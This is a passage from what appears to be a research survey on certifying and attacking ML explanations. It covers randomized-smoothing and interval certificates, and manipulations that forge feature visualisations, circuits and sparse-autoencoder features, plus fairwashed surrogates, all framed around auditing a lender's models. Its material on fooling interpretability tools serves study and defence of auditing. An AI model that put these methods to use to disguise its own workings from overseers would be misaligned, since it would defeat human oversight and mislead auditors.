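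Researchers use the same name for different guarantees. In one paper, "attributional robustness" means that the explanation is Lipschitz continuous. In others, it means that explanations stay similar for inputs within a given radius and of the same class. An auditor who receives a certificate therefore needs to see the formula and the values of K, ε and δ.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

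A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together. As long as no unit switches on or off, the gradient stays exactly the same. Lee and colleagues (2019) used this to calculate a radius within which equality holds. Inside the current piece, each unit's total is a linear function of the input, w · x + b, so the distance to the point where the unit switches is

|w · x + b| ÷ ‖w‖

and the smallest such distance over all units gives the radius.

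In the earlier example with one unit for debt and one for postcode, the applicant's values were −0.01 and 0.01, and both units switched at zero. The radius is therefore 0.01, and any smaller change leaves postcode with all the credit. The altered record that moved all the credit to debt was 0.028 away, so the certificate was correct but did not rule it out. Large networks have far more units, and the nearest switching point may be very close.

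Noppel and Wressnegger add that this method guarantees only that the gradient stays constant. An explanation method that multiplies the gradient by the input, for instance, still gives a slightly different explanation whenever the input changes.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad made manipulation harder in the tests described earlier but came with no guarantee. Levine and colleagues showed how to get a guarantee by averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. Their proof applies to any explanation method whose values lie between 0 and 1, and using it doesn't require knowing the network's structure.

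The proof works because two nearby pictures have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their average maps cannot differ much. Let ρ be the size of the change to the picture, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the function that converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve. If a pixel's average importance is a, the change can move Φ⁻¹(a) by at most ρ/σ. In the worst case an important pixel falls by that much while a less important one rises by the same amount. Writing H(r) for the r-th largest average, at least i of the top K pixels keep their place if

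Φ(Φ⁻¹(H(i)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ H(2K − i)

To certify that at least three of the top four pixels stay in the top four, for example, we compare the third pixel's average with the fifth's. If fewer than three stayed, at least two newcomers would have entered the top four. At least one would have come from sixth place or lower and overtaken one of the original top three, which the condition rules out. Suppose the two averages are 0.80 and 0.60, and σ is 0.15. For ρ = 0.03, the left side is 0.67, which is above 0.60, so the certificate holds. For ρ = 0.06, it drops to 0.52 and the certificate fails, although the explanation might still be stable.

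In practice the average is taken over a limited number of copies, which adds sampling error. Levine and colleagues calculated that with the usual 50 copies of a picture with 150,528 colour values, each average has a margin of error of 0.395. Two averages would have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the certificate could separate them. Using 8,192 copies reduced the margin to 0.031, but the guarantees for SmoothGrad were still too weak to be useful.

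Sparsified SmoothGrad modifies the explanation by setting the most important values in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging the maps. Each value's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks among the most important. This gave useful certificates on ImageNet photographs for changes of size 0.03, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. However, when the researchers attacked a slightly relaxed version on CIFAR-10, it was no more stable than an average of squared gradients, for which the same theory gives no useful certificate. The certificates also appeared loose for the large changes used in that test. An explanation without a useful certificate can therefore be as stable as one that has one.

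*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) tightened the bound and measured about 10 per cent better overlap than Sparsified SmoothGrad with only 50 copies. The test used an attack designed for plain gradients, not for either defended method, so its result is weaker evidence than the proof.

### Certificates for single pixels

A guarantee that 70 per cent of the top pixels will stay does not identify which ones. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, issue a separate certificate for each pixel:

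1. They add random noise to the picture 100 times and run the explanation method on each copy.
2. In each map they mark the top K per cent of pixels as important and the others as unimportant.
3. If a pixel falls in the same class in more than a share τ of noisy copies, they certify it as important or unimportant. Because 100 copies give only an estimate of that share, they apply a statistical test with 99.9 per cent confidence.
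4. They leave all other pixels uncertified and colour them grey.

The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

With their usual settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.67, or about 0.10. As with whole maps, a share of 0.75 lies 0.67 standard deviations above one half on the normal curve, and a change of 0.10 can lower the share by at most that distance, so it cannot fall below one half.

Suppose K is 30 and the method certifies a pixel on a dog's ear as important. Then, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that pixel would remain in the top 30 per cent in at least half of all noisy copies after any change to the picture totalling less than 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do for Levine and colleagues, an adversary could change about 650 of the picture's 150,528 colour values by one brightness level out of 255 within that limit. Changing every value by 8 levels, the size of change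 in many attacks on explanations, gives a total of 12.2, about 120 times the certified radius, so the guarantee does not cover attacks of that size.

A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter τ, and either one reduces the number of certified pixels. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, they could certify almost no pixels with 100 copies, because even if all 100 agree about a pixel, we can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that the true share is above about 0.93.

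The team tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks with 100 photographs. For explanations in terms of input pixels, the certified share was close to zero for plain gradients, integrated gradients and most similar methods. RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the answer changes, had the highest share, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Removing the pixels certified as important for these two methods also reduced the network's confidence fastest, which suggests that the stable pixels mattered to the answer.

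A map can also have a high certified share and still be uninformative. When the team applied the methods to the network's last spatial layer, plain gradients had some of the highest shares, but their maps showed nearly the same grid for every picture. In a test with four photographs in one frame, those maps pointed to the right photograph about as often as random guessing would.

The amount of computation depends on the explanation method. A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass for each noisy copy. RISE used 6,000 random masks for each map, so certifying one picture takes about 600,000 runs of the network. An auditor who had the weights could do this for a few disputed cases, but a lender probably could not do it for every decision.

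A certificate from smoothing covers only the averaged explanation, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary gradient map in the lender's report. Smoothing also suits images better than application forms, because a little noise in the pixels gives another possible image, while noise in a yes/no field can give a value like 0.85, which no applicant could have.

### Bounds over ranges of inputs and weights

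*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) calculates a lower and an upper limit for each feature's gradient without random sampling. The method replaces each input value with a range, such as x ± 0.02, and calculates the range of every unit's output, layer by layer. It then goes back through the network with ranges to obtain the limits for the gradients. These are gradients of the loss, a measure of the network's error that can be defined for any class. No change within the chosen input ranges can push a gradient outside its limits.

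The debt and postcode example has only one layer, so we can do the calculation for the gradient of the score by hand. Each value can move by 0.02.

| Type of unit | Gradient for debt | Gradient for postcode |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 4.3 to 5.2 | 4.7 to 5.7 |

For the ReLU model, the limits exclude almost nothing. For the softplus model, they guarantee that neither feature can receive nearly all the attribution, but the two features' ranges overlap, so they do not guarantee that postcode will always rank above debt.

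To rule out a particular false explanation that an adversary wants, Wicker and colleagues find the point within the limits closest to it. If the two differ by more than a chosen threshold, no allowed change can produce a successful forgery. To rule out any large change in the explanation, they instead check the point furthest from the original.

The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes, far less time than sampling. Its limits are always valid but can be much too wide, because it treats ranges as independent even when the quantities move together. For example, a value between 0 and 1 minus itself is 0, but subtracting the range 0 to 1 from itself gives a range from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over many layers. Wicker and colleagues therefore also train networks to have narrow limits. They report that theirs was the only training method that produced certified networks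 on all six of their data sets, which ranged from financial records to medical images. A lender could use this training, but an auditor who receives a finished model can only calculate the limits and may find them too wide to be useful.

The same calculation works with ranges for the weights. If every weight may change by up to 1 per cent of its size, the limits cover every altered model in that range. This would protect a customer who knows the original model and is worried about small changes to it, for example when somebody compresses it to run on a phone.

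### Explanations that remove features

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so limits on the gradient do not directly apply to them. According to Anani and colleagues, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), by Lin, Covert and Lee, proves an upper limit on how much attributions that work by removing features can change when the input changes.

SHAP illustrates why such limits exist. Each share is a weighted average of differences between two expected scores. If a change to the application moves every expected score by at most η, it moves each difference, and so each share, by at most 2η. For example, suppose the lender's score changes by at most 50 points per unit of change in the application. If the reference data stay the same, a change of 0.01 moves each expected score by at most half a point and each share by at most one point.

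The argument also works for two versions of a model, but only if their scores are close on all of SHAP's probe queries. Agreement on past applications would therefore not help an auditor bound the effect of Slack and colleagues' trick, because their models score probes by a different rule than real applications.

Researchers have extended certificates to other kinds of explanation. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) ranks training examples by their effect on an answer. On CIFAR-10, it certified the order of 68.7 per cent of pairs, while a simpler analysis certified none. *Certified Circuits* (2026) covers circuits, small sets of network components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It repeatedly deletes random parts of the data set used to find the circuit and keeps only decisions about components that remain stable, so a limited number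 of edits to that data set provably cannot change the circuit. This does not protect against an unsuitable data set chosen from the start.

Despite these results, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists certifiable attribution as future work. Existing certificates cover particular explanation methods and mostly very small changes.

### When a stable explanation helps the adversary

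A guarantee of stable explanations can help the fraudster from the start of the report, who wants a different decision with an ordinary-looking explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger argue that every guarantee in their hierarchy supports such an adversary. That seems too strong for guarantees with the same-class condition, which don't limit the explanations of two applications with different decisions and so neither help nor stop the fraudster.

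Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* that a normal explanation is little evidence that an answer is right. They altered time series, such as heart recordings, so that the model gave a wrong answer they had chosen while the explanation still highlighted the evidence for the original answer. The table shows results for the explanation tool TimeX++. Agreement measures how well the explanation picked out that evidence, and 1 is a perfect score.

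| Data and type of change | Answer changed as intended | Agreement of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random noise | 1.4% | 0.786 |
| Synthetic, ordinary attack on the answer | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| Synthetic, attack on both | 84.8% | 0.845 |
| Heart recordings, ordinary attack on the answer | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| Heart recordings, attack on both | 95.1% | 0.713 |

On the synthetic data, an auditor who looked for disturbed explanations would have noticed the ordinary attack but missed the attack on both the answer and the explanation. Explanations after the attack on both agreed better with the original evidence than explanations after harmless noise. The two attacks differed much less on heart recordings, where the ordinary attack had disturbed the explanation less. Wang and colleagues assumed an adversary with full knowledge of the model and the explanation tool. Their results show that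 a stable explanation is poor evidence of a stable answer, but not that certificates make this attack easier, because the study tested no certified explanations.

The remedy mentioned earlier, which requires explanations to change when the answer does, has the form

F(x) ≠ F(x̃) ⟹ d(h(x), h(x̃)) ≥ t

If t is larger than ε, this contradicts a guarantee of similarity that ignores the class, because two almost identical applications can fall on opposite sides of the lender's threshold. It is compatible with a guarantee of similarity within each class, but it still helps an adversary who wants to change both the answer and the explanation.

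The same-class condition is also crude because it treats a loan application with a 51 per cent predicted probability of repayment the same as one with 99 per cent, if both are approved. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that current measures of stability largely ignore such differences in the model's output. They propose a new definition of similar inputs so that a test exposes weaknesses in the explanation method rather than in the network.

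A better remedy is to certify the answer as well. Averaging over noisy copies can do this too. If the model gives the most common answer on at least a share p₁ of the copies and any other answer on at most p₂, that answer stays the most common for all changes smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.15 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.19. An adversary who stays within the smaller radius of 0.10 from the pixel example could change neither the answer nor the certified part of the explanation. The lender would have to base its decisions on the most common answer over noisy copies, because the certificate does not cover the model's single answer. The steadier explanations in Noppel's tests did not help this kind of adversary, probably because the answers were protected.

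### Models built to mislead

A certificate for small changes to inputs applies to a fixed model. The lender's model f′ = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) has the gradient (11, −10) at every point, so its explanation satisfies the equality guarantee for changes of any size. The original model f = x₁ has the gradient (1, 0) at every point and satisfies the same guarantee, so the certificates cannot show which explanation is misleading.

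Limits over ranges of weights do not solve this problem, because they cover only models close to the one the auditor receives. If that model is already manipulated, they prove only that its false explanation is stable. Starting from the honest model would not help much either, since the bank in the earlier example raised the weight on income from 0.1 to 400.1 to disguise its use of gender, and no realistic range would include that change. A lender with two models can obtain a valid certificate for the fair one and make decisions with the other, so the auditor also needs proof, perhaps cryptographic, that the certified model makes the decisions.

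## Feature visualisations, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A certificate covers the explanation of one input, but an auditor who has the weights can also study what a part of the network does in general. Suppose our lender also grants mortgages and uses an image network to value homes from street photographs. The auditor suspects that some unit responds to shop signs in foreign scripts and lowers the valuation. A unit is a single artificial neuron, or a channel, which detects one pattern anywhere in the picture. Feature visualisation produces an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, so she doesn't have to guess in advance what it responds to.

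### How the search makes an image

The software starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the unit's activity. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, write each step as

q → q + ε × ∇f(r(η(q)))

Here q is a list of numbers describing the image, often as a mixture of wave patterns, and η turns the list into pixels. The function r shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly at random, f is the unit's activity and ε is the step size. The wave patterns and random shifts help keep the search from ending in uninterpretable fine-grained noise. A simpler method skips the search and selects the real photographs that activate the unit most, usually the top five or ten.

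The images produced at each stage of a feature-visualisation search do not look like photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish them from photographs, and it was right about 99.5 per cent of held-out images. The model's valuations of real homes therefore do not depend on how a unit responds to the search images, so whoever builds the model can choose those responses, much as a lender can choose gradients in directions that lead away from the data.

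### Images that misrepresent a unit

Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. One design gives a unit two kinds of behaviour:

A(x) = F(x) if x is a photograph, and D(x) if x comes from the search

where F is the original unit and D produces the false image. A built-in detector decides which of the two applies, as in the models that fooled LIME and SHAP. The team used this design on Inception-V1, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, and gave every unit in the last layer the visualisation of an unrelated class. In another version the visualisation was the Mona Lisa. Changing the whole layer reduced accuracy from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because the detector occasionally mistook a photograph for a search image. The team also proved that such a network always exists if photographs and search images never coincide.

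Their other design needs no detector, because search images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. They modified ResNet-50, another image network, by adding components that stay inactive at the levels of activity photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both designs add parts to the network, and Bareeva and colleagues point out that an auditor can easily find these by inspecting the architecture. Their own method, gradient slingshots, keeps the architecture and retrains the existing weights. The search starts from a known kind of noise, so its route to a chosen false image is predictable, and the method exploits this. The retraining changes the unit's response along that route and penalises changes in its response to real images.

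A manipulation of ResNet-50 made the visualisation of its "wolf spider" unit resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Resemblance was measured with CLIP, a separate network that assigns similar codes to images with similar content, on a scale where 1 means identical. It rose from 0.53 to 0.69, while ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent. The new image had the dog's fur and eyes and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's composition. Raising the resemblance to 0.72 lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points.

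Larger networks lost less accuracy when manipulated. Among 16 networks trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the smallest lost 51 percentage points and the largest about 2. A lender can choose a network with plenty of spare capacity, so network size gives the auditor little protection.

Bareeva and colleagues also used the method to hide a fault in a weapon detector, which they had trained on data that labelled assault rifles as harmless. In the original model, the visualisation of the internal feature for assault rifles showed a rifle. An auditor who saw it could have found that the feature pushed the model towards "no weapon", and so discovered the fault. After the manipulation, the visualisation showed a penguin, and its resemblance to the chosen penguin photograph had risen from 0.60 to 0.88. The feature still separated rifles from other pictures perfectly, and the model still recognised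 98.0 per cent of other weapons, compared with 99.3 per cent before.

### Comparing the image with real photographs

Bareeva and colleagues propose a simple defence, which is to look at the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. They compared the top 100 before and after the manipulation. The Jaccard similarity of the two lists was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit, so about 91 and 72 photographs stayed in the top 100. None of the rifle feature's top 100 showed a penguin. An auditor who saw a penguin in the visualisation and rifles in the photographs would know something was wrong. The auditor would need photographs that included rifles, though, and the team warns that the check may work less well on unusual inputs.

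The photographs that most strongly activate a channel can also mislead an auditor. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained AlexNet, an older image network, to replace the top photographs for every channel in a layer. For many channels, goldfish filled some or all of the top ten places. The same pattern appeared with photographs the team had not used in the retraining, so an auditor who brought her own would probably have been misled as well. Early layers, which detect edges and colours, were much harder to manipulate than late ones.

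The images found by search hardly changed in that study. One channel's visualisation still suggested cats when most of its top photographs showed goldfish, so comparing the two would have exposed the manipulation. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) then changed both the visualisations and the top images at once, using a method they call ProxPulse, in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*.

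| Manipulation | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Searched image | Top photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in detector | Inception-V1 | 69.1% | 68.7% | Changes | Stay |
| Silent components | ResNet-50 | – | No change | Changes | Stay |
| Gradient slingshot | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.1% | Changes | Mostly stay |
| Goldfish in the top ten | AlexNet | 56.5% | 56.3% | Mostly stays | Change |
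| ProxPulse | AlexNet | 56.5% | 56.0% | Changes | Change |

Comparing the two kinds of example can catch the first four manipulations in the table but not ProxPulse. But ProxPulse left almost every channel in the layer with the same searched image, which an auditor who looked at more than one channel would notice. A lender could try to avoid detection by manipulating only the channel it wants to hide.

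ProxPulse also changed how some of the channels behave. Nanfack and colleagues ranked photographs by how strongly they excited each channel before and after the manipulation, then measured the correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the correlation was 0.75, so the channels behaved much as before. In the layer before it, the correlation was −0.28. The channels there now respond to different things, and their new feature visualisations may describe them fairly accurately. The network's answers stay the same because later layers adjust. An auditor who looks at photographs from across a channel's range of activity, not only the top, has a better chance of seeing what the channel mostly does. This approach would need to be tested against an adversary who expects it.

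The 2023 study also used top photographs for fairwashing. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues picked 200 units in AlexNet whose automatically generated descriptions related to people, and retrained the network so that these units responded similarly to photographs of both genders. For one unit, the ratio of the rarer gender to the more common one among the top 30 photographs almost doubled. The network's decisions remained about as unequal. The rate at which it correctly recognised baseball players differed between the genders by 77 percentage points before the retraining and 73 after. The scenario assumes that the auditor has no test photographs labelled by gender, with which she could measure that gap directly.

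### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

Geirhos and colleagues proposed another check. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They tested this on an unmanipulated Inception-V1, using units in the last layer, where each unit's class is known. For every layer they calculated

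similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) ÷ (s_same − s_diff)

where each s is a rank correlation between the activity that two pictures cause in that layer. The correlation s_vis compares a visualisation with photographs of its class, s_same compares photographs of the same class, and s_diff compares photographs of different classes. If the three are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity is 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1, so the visualisation is only slightly closer to its own class than an unrelated photograph would be. The team compared a sample of pictures from ten classes, because a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

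The similarity was close to zero through the first two-thirds of the network, where a visualisation of a cat had about as much in common with photographs of pizza as with photographs of cats. It rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers would not matter if they came from a visualisation's unusual colours or textures, but the low similarity extended to middle layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one visualisation method.

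The check has a serious limitation for our auditor. Even a network that nobody has manipulated fails it, so a low score does not show that the lender has tampered with anything. Top photographs pass automatically because they are natural images, even after somebody has manipulated the network to change which photographs are selected. The check is also hard to apply to units in the middle of a network, where nobody knows for certain which photographs a unit is meant to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues offer it mainly to developers of new visualisation methods, and say that a pass does not prove a method trustworthy.

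### What the strongest response can reveal

Could a better search solve the problem? Geirhos and colleagues prove that it could not, so long as the method only reports which inputs excite a unit most and least. They assume a perfect search that returns four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A feature visualisation shows the user the inputs that produce a unit's lowest and highest activity, along with those activity levels, f_min and f_max. The user then tries to predict the unit's activity on other inputs. If she always guesses the midpoint between f_min and f_max, she will never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that, for many broad classes of function, she cannot be sure of doing better. However she reads the visualisation, there is another unit with exactly the same visualisation on which her prediction is wrong by at least half the range for some input.

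Even a unit that computes a simple weighted sum can be impossible to identify. Suppose s measures how prominent foreign-script signs are in a street photograph, and g how much greenery there is, both from 0 to 1. Consider two units:

A = 0.99s − 0.01g + 0.01

B = 0.01s − 0.99g + 0.99

Units A and B both have their highest activity, 1, on a street with signs and no greenery, and their lowest, 0, on a street with greenery and no signs. Their visualisations are therefore identical. But on a street with both signs and greenery, A's activity is 0.99 and B's is 0.01. The auditor cannot tell from the visualisation whether the unit responds to foreign signs or to a lack of greenery, which is what she needs to know in a discrimination case. Geirhos and colleagues add that a search with a penalty on extreme inputs might tell such simple units apart.

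| What the user knows about the unit | Can she predict its activity, exactly or approximately? | Can she predict whether it is nearer the highest or lowest level? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
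| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A feature visualisation does not guarantee a good prediction of how a unit will respond, though the prediction can still be right. Borowski and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw visualisations of a unit could tell better than chance which of two photographs excited it more, although one photograph in each pair excited the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. Geirhos and colleagues reply that for every unit people read correctly, there is another with the same visualisation that they would read wrongly. They leave open which kind ordinary training tends to produce. That question matters a lot to a researcher studying an honest network,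 but less to our auditor, because a dishonest lender can choose the misleading kind.

The theorems suggest building networks from simpler units, because a visualisation can reveal more about them. As a first test, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps for 84 units in Inception-V1. People understood the units with straighter paths somewhat better (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their scores). The team calls this evidence preliminary, but advises auditors much more firmly that feature visualisation is not a reliable tool for somebody who did not train the model. They recommend it for exploring a network rather than for confirming a claim about it.

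### Circuits

A visualisation shows a unit in isolation, while a circuit shows how connected units combine simple patterns into complex ones, such as a dog's head. The 2024 study by Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky found circuits by pruning. For a chosen unit with activity f, the method gives each weight w in the earlier layers the score

|w × ∂f/∂w|

averages the scores over each small filter, and keeps only the filters with the highest averages. The remaining network should still reproduce the chosen unit's activity.

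Circuits resisted ProxPulse at first. In the AlexNet circuit the team examined most closely, at least half of the channels shown in each earlier layer remained after the manipulation, most with similar visualisations. When the team pruned the circuit to 30 per cent of its parameters, the false image almost completely disappeared, because pruning removed the minor change ProxPulse had made to the network. An auditor could therefore visualise a unit in both the full network and its pruned circuit, and investigate further if the images differ greatly. However, pruning may also alter the image of an unmanipulated unit.

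The team then designed CircuitBreaker, a manipulation of the circuits themselves. It keeps the chosen unit's visualisation roughly the same but lowers the scores of the filters that used to rank highest. They tested it on ten units in each of three AlexNet layers. The new filter rankings correlated little with the old ones, except in the chosen unit's own layer, and the circuits now contained mostly different channels. The network stayed about as accurate as before, and the new circuits reproduced the chosen units' activity as well as the old ones had, at least when they kept more than half of the parameters. The old and new circuits both looked plausible, so an auditor who saw only the new one would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

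CircuitBreaker worked less well when the team tried to manipulate several circuits at once while preserving the network's accuracy. This favours an auditor who examines many units without announcing which ones. The team tested no defence of its own and calls for research on defences. The circuit certificates described earlier would not help, because they cover changes to the data set and CircuitBreaker changes the network.

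### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes any one label for it misleading. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to get features with one meaning each, mostly in language models, so we can return to the lender whose language model reads applicants' letters. The autoencoder computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the language model's internal activity at one point in the text, z lists the activity of the features, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. The function φ sets all but the strongest values to zero, so that only a few features are active at a time. The W's and b's are numbers learned in training, and researchers call the whole set of features a dictionary. People, or another language model, then label each feature by reading texts that activate it.

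*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) defined four scenarios and measured how much the active features shift when somebody changes a single token (a word or part of a word) in the text.

| | All active features | One chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Move away from the original text | Make the active features differ as much as possible | Switch on one of the least active features, or switch off one of the most active |
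| Move towards an unrelated text | Make the active features match the other text's | Switch on a feature that only the other text activates, or switch off one that only the original activates |

The experiments used three small open language models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and included harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art or science. To measure overlap across the whole set of features, the team counted how many of the k most active features the two texts shared and divided by k. If they share 12 of 50, the overlap is 24 per cent.

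In the main experiment, on Gemma2-9B, changing one token reduced the feature overlap with the original text to between 20 and 30 per cent. When the change was meant to imitate an unrelated text, overlap with that text nearly doubled. More than 60 per cent of individually chosen features could be switched on or off, and about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch them off. Only attempts to switch on the least active features failed consistently, probably because many of these features never activate on any text. Results on the other models and texts followed the same trends.

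As a baseline for ordinary changes, Li and colleagues also had another language model replace one word with a synonym, which left an overlap of 66 to 73 per cent, depending on the model and dictionary. Part of the instability therefore occurs without an adversary. But the synonyms never switched any of the chosen features on or off, so the results for individual features are the clearest evidence that deliberate changes have effects that ordinary ones don't.

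The manipulation seemed to have little effect on the language model itself. The team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept such as "this request is harmful" directly from h. After the manipulation, the share of texts in which the probes missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by less than 2.5 points in most tests. The model's summaries of the texts rarely mentioned the changed token.

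A feature can disappear even when h has hardly changed. Suppose a feature becomes active when its value before φ exceeds 4.9. In the original letter the value is 5.0, so the feature is active. Changing one word lowers the value to 4.8, and the autoencoder outputs zero. The model's activity in that direction has dropped by 4 per cent, but an auditor who reads only the list of active features no longer sees the concept. Li and colleagues did not test how often thresholds were responsible.

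The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the attack would work on longer texts, since one token makes up far more of a 15-token sentence than of a letter. The team added a short prompt asking what the text was about and read the features at the end of it, but an auditor could also read them at every word. The adversary also needed the model's gradients, which an applicant would not normally have. However, altered texts still worked on other language models, though noticeably less well, so an applicant who practised on a public model might have some success.

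### Checking a feature's label

Li and colleagues did not test any defences. Researchers might try intervening on the feature, comparing several dictionaries, or training dictionaries to be robust. In a limited search of work from 2025 and 2026, we found no tests of these three defences against deliberate manipulation. We can still use what is known about the manipulations to judge how well each defence might work.

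To check a label by intervention, the auditor switches the feature off and sees whether the answer changes. If the label is "foreign-sounding name" and switching the feature off turns refusals into approvals, the model was probably using that feature. This tests what the feature does, whereas a label only describes when the feature is active. But switching a feature off means subtracting its contribution from the model's activity, and a manipulated letter may already have set that contribution to zero. In the example above, the auditor would subtract nothing, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the concept played no part. She should instead remove the feature's whole direction from h, where most of it is still present.

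Like LIME's probes, intervention is weak against a lender who builds the model, because removing a feature may put the model in a state that no real letter produces. The safest interventions keep the model close to the activity that real letters produce, for example by replacing the feature's value with its value from a similar letter.

The evidence for linear probes is stronger, because they kept detecting the concept when the autoencoder's features changed. An auditor could train a probe for each concept that matters to her and investigate letters where the probe and the autoencoder disagree. She would need to know the concepts in advance and have example letters for each. Li and colleagues did not aim the changes in their experiment at the probes, so the result is weak evidence of how probes would perform against an adversary who expects both tools.

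Using several independently trained dictionaries would force an adversary to mislead all of them with the same text. The weaker results on other language models give some hope that a change aimed at one dictionary would work less well on another. But different language models differ more than two dictionaries for the same model do. An adversary who knew all the dictionaries could also target them all at once, as Noppel did with three explanation methods.

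The auditor would also have to work out which features correspond across dictionaries. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best feature for detecting a concept may be better described by a different concept. Suppose 45 letters contain a foreign-sounding name. One feature is active in 40 of them, more than any other feature, and also in 60 letters with other unusual words. It is the dictionary's best detector of foreign-sounding names, but "unusual word" describes it better. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree about a letter without any manipulation, because their labels are imprecise.

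Li and colleagues say that current dictionaries are not trained to be robust. They suggest using their altered texts to find and discard unstable features, which would leave a smaller but more stable set. Discarding features could remove one the auditor needs, and a feature that survives one set of altered texts may fail on a stronger set. Li and colleagues expect that their manipulations would have been more effective with more computing power.

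Two related papers report encouraging results, but neither tests whether an autoencoder's explanations withstand manipulation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders rebuild the activity of image networks more accurately when the networks have had adversarial training. Accurate rebuilding does not guarantee that the same features stay active when the input changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts an autoencoder into a language model and finds that texts designed to attack the original model work less well on the modified one, especially when few features can be active at once. This protects the model's answers but does not show whether a label such as "foreign-sounding name" still applies after somebody has changed the letter.

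All the manipulations of sparse autoencoders described here change the text, which an applicant can do. A lender that supplies the dictionary has an easier option, because it can also write the labels. An auditor with the model's weights can avoid this by training her own dictionary on letters she has chosen and labelling the features herself, so that she depends on the lender only for the model.

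## Substitute models and selective explanations

Most of the manipulations described so far require someone to alter an input, a data sample or a model. A lender can also mislead an auditor without altering any of these, because many different explanations fit the same model fairly well and the lender can choose the one that makes it look best. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. Instead of telling a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she belonged to that group, the bank can tell her that she would have got it with twice the income.

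### Searching for a surrogate that looks fair

Suppose our auditor asks for a general account of the model, and the lender gives her a surrogate, a short list of if-then rules with high fidelity. Fidelity measures how often the surrogate and the model agree, but not which applicants they disagree about, so the lender can choose a surrogate that hides a difference in how the model treats different groups.

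Say the model approves 300 of 500 applicants from the city's majority (60 per cent) and 200 of 500 from a minority (40 per cent). A surrogate that approves 50 more minority applicants, and otherwise copies the model, halves the gap from 20 to 10 percentage points and still has a fidelity of 95 per cent. Approving 100 more removes the gap completely, at a fidelity of 90 per cent. In general, the fidelity the lender must give up is

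share of applicants in the smaller group × reduction in the gap

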